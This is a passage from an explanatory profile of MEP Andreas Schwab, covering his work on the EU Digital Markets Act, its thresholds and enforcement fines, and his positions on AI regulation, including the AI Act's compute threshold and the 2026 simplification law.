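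3. **Designation.** A company that meets these thresholds has two months to tell the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company can argue that its service is not an important gateway despite the numbers. Apple succeeded with this argument for iMessage, and Microsoft for Bing. The Commission can also designate a smaller company, but only after a market investigation.
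4. **Compliance.** The gatekeeper has six months to bring the designated services into line.

The duties differ by service. These are the ones that have mattered most so far:

- A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from different services without the user's consent.
- It must let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. An app developer, for example, can point users to its own website.
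- It may not rank its own products above those of rivals.
- It must let users remove preinstalled apps, change default settings and install apps from other stores.
- It must give other companies' devices and software access to the same features of its operating system that its own products use.
- It may not use confidential data from the businesses on its platform to compete with them.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide yearly turnover for a breach, or up to 20% for a similar breach within eight years. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. After three decisions against a gatekeeper in eight years, the Commission can investigate whether it breaks the rules systematically. It can then order changes to the business, including a break-up if nothing milder would work, so the idea of unbundling did become part of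 EU law.

### What Parliament changed

The Commission published its draft on 15 December 2020. In his first draft, of June 2021, Schwab proposed thresholds of €10 billion in turnover and €100 billion in market value, much higher than the Commission's. He wanted the Commission to concentrate on a handful of companies. Other groups wanted the law to cover more companies, and he had to lower his thresholds.

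| Subject | Commission's draft, 2020 | Parliament's position, 2021 | Final law, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly turnover in Europe | €6.5 billion | €8 billion | €7.5 billion |
| Market value | €65 billion | €80 billion | €75 billion |
| Types of service | Eight | Browsers, virtual assistants and connected TVs added | Browsers and virtual assistants added |
| Opening up to rival services | No general duty for messaging apps or social networks | Both must connect with rivals | Messaging apps only, in stages |
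| Targeted advertising to minors | No ban | Ban | No ban here, but one for online platforms in the Digital Services Act |
| Fines, as a share of worldwide turnover | Up to 10% | From 4% to 20% | Up to 10%, or 20% for repeat breaches |
| Takeovers by companies that keep breaking the rules | No specific ban | The Commission could restrict them | The Commission can ban them for a time |

A hypothetical online marketplace illustrates the effect of the thresholds. It has had an EU turnover of €7 billion in each of the last three years, has a market value of €70 billion, and operates in ten member states with 50 million monthly users and 30,000 sellers. It would have met both financial thresholds in the Commission's draft, which required only one. It would have met neither in Parliament's version and meets neither in the final law, so the Commission would have to open a market investigation to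 designate it. But if its average market value rose to €76 billion the next year, it would meet the final law's financial test even if its EU sales didn't grow.

The market value test counts the whole company, including its business outside Europe. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, objected that its value came mostly from China and that its European turnover was below the threshold. The EU's General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge in July 2024.

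The messaging rule was Parliament's most ambitious addition. People join the messaging app that their friends use, so a better or more private app has trouble attracting users. If the apps connect, a user of a small one can write to somebody on WhatsApp without joining it. Security experts warned that connecting apps could weaken the encryption that keeps everyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. The final law therefore requires the gatekeeper to preserve security, and it phases in the duty to connect. Individual chats came first, group chats followed two years after the gatekeeper's designation, and voice and video calls are due four years after designation.

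The duty has achieved little. A rival has to ask for the connection, and Signal and Threema, both known for privacy, said they would not. WhatsApp began to connect with two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025.

Schwab won large majorities throughout. IMCO backed his report in November 2021 by 42 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 15 December by 642 to 8, with 46 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 24 March 2022, after only about three months of trilogues. IMCO approved the deal in May by 43 to 1, with 1 abstention, and the full Parliament followed on 5 July by 588 to 11, with 31 abstentions. The law has applied since May 2023, and the first gatekeepers had to comply by March 2024.

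### Was the law aimed at American companies?

Schwab had faced this charge since 2014, when the US government and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objected to the resolution on search engines. CCIA's *EU Parliament Passes Resolution To Pressure EC to Consider Unbundling Search Services* (2014) described the vote as a political move after an independent investigation had failed to satisfy Google's critics. "We don't want to bash anyone," Schwab told Bloomberg. PYMNTS reported a joint statement in which he and Tremosa said they were against monopolies, not against Google.

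There was evidence for both sides. Fortune's *Behind Google's Europe woes, American accents* (2014) reported that American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, belonged to one of the groups that had complained about Google. But it also found some real hostility to the United States among European politicians, a year after the revelations about American surveillance. The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Supporting consumer rights in the digital single market* (2014), cites an earlier resolution on surveillance by the US National Security Agency, a reference that was not in Schwab's motion.

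In 2021 Schwab gave his critics stronger grounds for criticism when he told the Financial Times that the DMA should deal with the biggest problems first, by which he meant Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, and perhaps the Chinese company Alibaba. He saw no point in adding a European company just to please President Biden. In June 2021 the US National Security Council complained that his remarks made cooperation on regulation very difficult.

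Schwab defended himself by arguing that the law should target platforms with market power, and that the largest happened to be American. Opponents of his high thresholds replied that a platform can harm the businesses that depend on it wherever it is based. European hotels, for instance, wanted the law to cover Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but belongs to an American group. Schwab's first draft would have made its inclusion less likely.

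The final thresholds do not depend on nationality, and they cover more than the five companies Schwab named. The Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft in September 2023 and Booking in May 2024. Six of the seven are American-owned. That alone does not prove bias, since few European platforms come near the thresholds. But politicians chose the thresholds with particular companies in mind, and Schwab said so more openly than most.

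### Enforcement so far

The Commission imposed its first DMA fines in April 2025, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. Apple had restricted how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their data for advertising. The Commission decided that Meta had not offered them the free, less personalised version that the law requires.

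Both cases have since ended in negotiated changes. In December 2025 the Commission accepted Meta's offer to alter its advertising model, and in August 2026 Apple proposed new fees and terms for developers. According to Datta in *L'UE peine à bousculer les géants de la tech*, the Commission called Apple's terms important progress compared with before the DMA and said it planned no further fines. The Commission did not impose daily penalties in either case.

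The complainants are unhappy. The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents companies including Spotify and Epic Games, told Datta that Apple's new terms still break the law and suggested that developers may have to sue for damages. Sébastien Pant of the consumer organisation BEUC pointed out that the DMA deliberately provides for dialogue with companies, but he thought Meta's change had not fixed the problem for which the Commission fined it.

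In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million, as iBusiness' *890 Millionen Euro* reported. One fine concerned how Google displays competitors' offers in its search results, the issue Schwab and Tremosa had raised in 2014. The other concerned limits on how apps from the Google Play store can direct customers to other ways of buying.

All these fines are far below the ceiling of 10% of yearly worldwide turnover. Apple's was less than 0.2%. The Commission is supposed to aim for a decision within 12 months of opening a case. It opened all these cases in March 2024 and took 13 months to decide those against Apple and Meta, but about 28 months for Google. Even 28 months is much shorter than the seven years it needed for the first Google fine under ordinary competition law.

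The Commission has done well in court. On 8 July 2026 Apple lost its challenge to the decision that the DMA applies to its iOS operating system and App Store, according to AFP's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). If Apple had won, the Commission would have lost the basis for many of its demands about the iPhone.

It is harder to show that the law has changed the markets. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group, told Datta that he had seen no major shift beyond small gains for independent browsers at the expense of Google's Chrome. Pál Szilágyi, a law professor in Budapest, was more pessimistic. He cited a study of the screens on which iPhone users now choose a browser. It found that Apple's Safari lost users mainly to Chrome, so in that case the law moved customers from one gatekeeper to another. He also said that European companies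 were no better able to challenge the American giants after three years. That is a stricter test than the DMA's stated aim, which is to keep markets open and fair for any competitor.

Consumers have noticed the law most when products arrive late. Apple held back several features in the EU from 2024 onwards, saying that the duty to open its system to rivals would put privacy and security at risk. The Commission says that the DMA does not stop Apple from launching anything and that the delays are Apple's own choice. In June 2026 a delay to a new AI version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, turned this into a wider consumer issue, according to Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026). Users notice the delays immediately, while any benefit from new competitors would take years to appear.

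Meanwhile, American pressure has grown. The White House called the April 2025 fines "economic extortion", and that August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Schwab has responded by insisting on enforcement. He said in the EPP Group's *European rules for Europe!* (2025) that protecting European sovereignty means setting digital rules "and making sure they are respected". He added that the DMA had already inspired similar models in London and Tokyo. Britain and Japan have both passed laws that regulate large platforms in advance.

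He has also argued for faster procedures, so that companies that break EU law are penalized sooner. He did so after the Commission fined the social network X in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online content and transparency. According to osna.fm's *EU Defends Google, X Action Amid Transparency Push*, Schwab said the fine was not directed at Elon Musk, X's owner, and rejected the idea of a conflict between Europe and the United States.

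## What has he said and done about artificial intelligence?

Schwab had no named role in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which passed in 2024. IMCO handled it jointly with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian Liberal. The EPP's shadow rapporteurs were Deirdre Clune in IMCO and Axel Voss in LIBE. As the EPP's coordinator in IMCO, Schwab could influence the group's position, but Clune and Voss did the negotiating. Schwab drafted a committee opinion in 2020 and later argued in speeches and an article that regulators should concentrate on the largest AI companies.

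### The 2020 opinion on AI and the state

In 2020 Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs was preparing a report on AI and international law. Its rapporteur, Gilles Lebreton of the French far right, devoted much of it to military uses. Schwab drafted IMCO's opinion, which the committee adopted on 7 July 2020 by 39 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. The full report includes the opinion (European Parliament, 2021).

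Schwab's main concern was the use of AI by public authorities. The IMCO committee asked governments to assess the risks before automating work that involves state authority, such as the administration of justice, and to consider safeguards such as supervision by a qualified professional. It said humans must always bear ultimate responsibility for decisions that put the public interest at risk. It also wanted clearer rules on liability and on explaining decisions, to establish how far a state could rely on AI without violating the right to a fair trial.

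Much of the opinion relied on laws that Schwab had steered. He derived the principle of human responsibility from the 2018 directive on regulated professions, which is weak support because that directive covers national limits on who may practise. IMCO also wanted robots to meet the safety rules of the Machinery Directive wherever they count as machines, and it cited the NIS Directive in a warning about AI-related cyberattacks. *Activities of Andreas SCHWAB related to 2020/2013(INI)*, a page on the parliamentary tracking site Parltrack, lists two amendments he made to his own draft. In one he asked governments to apply the professions directive properly, and in the other to help people in regulated professions adapt their digital skills to AI.

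The opinion had no legal force, but parts of it appeared in later texts. According to Parltrack, Parliament adopted Lebreton's report in January 2021 by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, and kept the call to assess risks before automating state functions. The AI Act later classed many systems that help judges as high-risk and required human oversight of them. Schwab deserves little of the credit, because many other people had asked for the same thing.

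That summer he was also shadow rapporteur on IMCO's opinion about AI in policing and criminal justice. There he argued for a common European approach to keep national rules from fragmenting the single market, according to Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Andreas SCHWAB related to 2020/2016(INI)*.

### His case for regulating the largest developers

Schwab gave his fullest account of AI in *To Support Start-Ups in the EU and Avoid AI Risks*, published around the end of 2024 in The European Files, a Brussels policy magazine. He proposed shifting regulation away from small and medium-sized firms and towards big tech's most powerful general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. He thought this would both make European companies more competitive and reduce the worst risks.

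Schwab had severe risks in mind. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just won a Nobel Prize and who warns about increasingly capable systems. Schwab argued that even the developers do not understand how their models work inside, so the models can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw. He mentioned models that make it easier to obtain biological weapons, that nobody can interpret, or that people might not be able to control. He left out discrimination and disinformation, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

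His first proposal was to apply advanced safety duties only to the largest and most expensive models, which the AI Act already did. He did not ask for stricter duties than those in the Act.

He also wanted fair competition in Europe and enforcement of European rules abroad. The DMA does not mention AI explicitly, but he pointed out that it already regulates how gatekeepers rank content, handle data and sell advertising, and that they increasingly use AI to do these things. To stop foreign companies from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules, he suggested using Europe's position in the supply chain for computer chips and relying on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of global companies to follow EU rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs more.

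He did not explain that last idea, which is the boldest in the article. Europe's strongest asset in the chip industry is probably ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government decides on most of ASML's export licences, and a threat to withhold machines over AI rules would probably provoke retaliation from the United States.

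Finally, he called for public investment. He cited a report on EU competitiveness in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, found that private investment in AI was seven times higher in the United States than in Europe. Schwab wanted more training in schools, universities and workplaces, and incentives for specialists to stay in Europe. He also supported the proposal in the EPP's 2024 election manifesto for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The project would give small firms, universities and civil society groups access to resources that they cannot afford alone.

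In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that companies and researchers can share. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. The plan meets Schwab's demand for shared resources, but the gigafactories are separate centres run largely by private partners, unlike CERN, which is a single laboratory with a common research programme.

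Schwab's aims are in tension, because competition law is supposed to bring more companies into a market, but if the most capable models are dangerous, more companies building them could increase the danger. His response was to steer European firms towards specialised tools, such as software that detects diseases early, which he thought would bring many of the benefits without the largest risks.

But the AI Act also has strict rules for specialised tools. It classes systems as high-risk by their use, whatever their size, and a diagnostic tool that counts as a medical device usually falls into that class. A small company making such a tool can therefore face heavier duties than one making a mid-sized chatbot. Focusing on the largest models spares small firms only if politicians also lighten the rules for high-risk uses, which Schwab's article did not discuss in detail.

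### The threshold for the largest models

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. In the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models. The compromise put the heaviest duties only on the most capable models.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common estimate of the total is:

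operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The factor of six arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameter. With 15 trillion tokens, the estimate gives these results:

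| Model size | Operations | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion parameters | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

A developer whose model is above the threshold must test it for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class, for instance because of its abilities or number of users.

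Schwab wrote that the threshold spares small firms because models above it cost tens of millions of euros, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI. A rough check supports him. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same price per operation, a run at the threshold of 10^25 would cost about $17 million, which few small firms could pay, even before salaries and failed experiments.

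Even so, small developers of general-purpose models still have some duties under the Act. They must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy, and unless they release the model openly, they must also document it for regulators and customers. European start-ups can cross the threshold too, not just large American companies. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, probably did so in 2024 with its largest models.

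DeepSeek's model also shows that the threshold is a weak measure of danger. V3 came close to the best American models of the time with only a third of the operations needed to reach the threshold. Better training methods let developers get more from the same amount of computing. If they matched the 400-billion-parameter model in the table with a quarter of the operations, the new model would need 9 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold, though it would be just as capable.

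A threshold based on computing power is still useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a working model. But a fixed number soon goes out of date, because better methods will allow more dangerous models to be built with less computing power than the threshold, and cheaper computing will lead more small firms to exceed it. The Commission can change the number without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects, and it will probably have to combine the number with tests of what models can do.

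### Bringing cloud and AI under the DMA

Schwab was worried about competition in AI before he wrote about its dangers. According to PYMNTS's *Andreas Schwab Reflects on Calls for Dynamic Enforcement in Digital Markets*, he said at a conference in March 2024 that big tech's resources for developing AI could lead to monopolies and that delay in digital markets can do irreversible harm.

In January 2025 he went further and asked the Commission to treat cloud computing and AI as core platform services, the services for which it can designate gatekeepers. He wanted it to act before American and Chinese companies controlled the market, according to Corlin's *DMA should urgently apply to cloud and AI, lead lawmaker warns*. Customers rent computing power and storage from cloud providers, and he said that changing provider "is extremely complicated" once they have adapted their systems. That same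 week the British competition authority provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns from their cloud services well above their cost of capital.

His request raised two different legal problems. Cloud computing was already on the DMA's list, but no provider had met the thresholds for designation. The DMA counts monthly users and yearly business users, which suits social networks and app stores better than a service sold mainly to companies. The Commission could still designate a cloud provider after a market investigation. AI was not on the list, so the Commission would have to investigate and propose an amendment, which Parliament and the Council would then have to pass.

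Daniel Friedlaender, head of the European office of the trade group CCIA, opposed adding AI to the core platform services. He told Corlin that AI cannot be such a service itself because it is a technology behind many services, including search engines and social networks. Schwab partly agreed, saying that AI services depend on the cloud but that AI "is not yet that much part of the gatekeeper services". He still thought the Commission should consider acting on it early.

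Friedlaender's distinction makes sense for a model that other companies build into their products, but a chatbot is a service with its own users. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the DMA's threshold of 45 million. The DMA already covers virtual assistants and search engines, and the Commission could try to classify a chatbot as one of these without changing the law.

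The Commission had reasons to hesitate. It was unclear how to define an AI category and which companies would qualify, according to *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, an August 2025 analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. The Commission held that the DMA can cover AI when a gatekeeper builds it into a designated service. For example, a gatekeeper that runs an online marketplace may not use its sellers' confidential sales data to train AI that helps it compete with them. Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned takeovers of digital companies, and many of these notifications have concerned AI firms.

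Schwab got much of what he wanted on cloud computing in November 2025, when the Commission opened two market investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the DMA even though they do not meet its thresholds. It aimed to finish them in about 12 months. A third investigation, with a target of 18 months, concerns whether the DMA's rules, many of which were written with consumer services in mind, suit cloud computing. Another EU law, the Data Act, already makes it easier to change cloud provider and is due to end switching charges in January 2027.

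The Commission has so far addressed AI through services it had already designated. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. The proceedings also covered whether chatbot providers can get data from Google's search engine. The Commission included AI in its consultation for the DMA's first review, which the law required by May 2026.

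By October 2025, Schwab was arguing on grounds of sovereignty as well as competition. In a statement on digital rules that month, he also said that the EU cannot be sovereign if its "digital backbone" depends on technology and platforms that others control, according to the EPP Group.

### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. The technical standards for complying with the Act were late, and so were many of the national bodies that supervise and certify AI systems. These delays were making compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

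The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari of the EPP Group for IMCO and Michael McNamara, an Irish Liberal, for LIBE. In March 2026 the two committees adopted their report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to *Projects & Resources* (2026), the news page of the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. The committees wanted to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028.

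Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, besides the delay, it bans AI tools that create fake nude images of people without their consent, in response to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. The law also removes overlaps with the EU's machinery rules, which replaced the directive that Schwab steered in his first term. It extends some of the AI Act's concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It also narrows the definition of "safety component", so that an AI feature that only makes a machine more convenient does not count as high-risk.

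These changes give some relief to makers of the specialised tools that Schwab had wanted to encourage. The delay does not affect the duties for the largest models, which have applied since August 2025.

Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. In the EPP Group, 167 members voted for it, none voted against and one abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Another 16 did not vote, so the group's totals do not show how Schwab voted.

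Kokalari and Voss argued publicly for the changes on the group's behalf. In the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), they called for lower costs, fewer overlapping rules and more time for companies to prepare. Schwab was still a member of IMCO, but his own detailed statements on AI date from 2024 and early 2025, before he took over CONT. CONT had no formal role in amending the AI Act.
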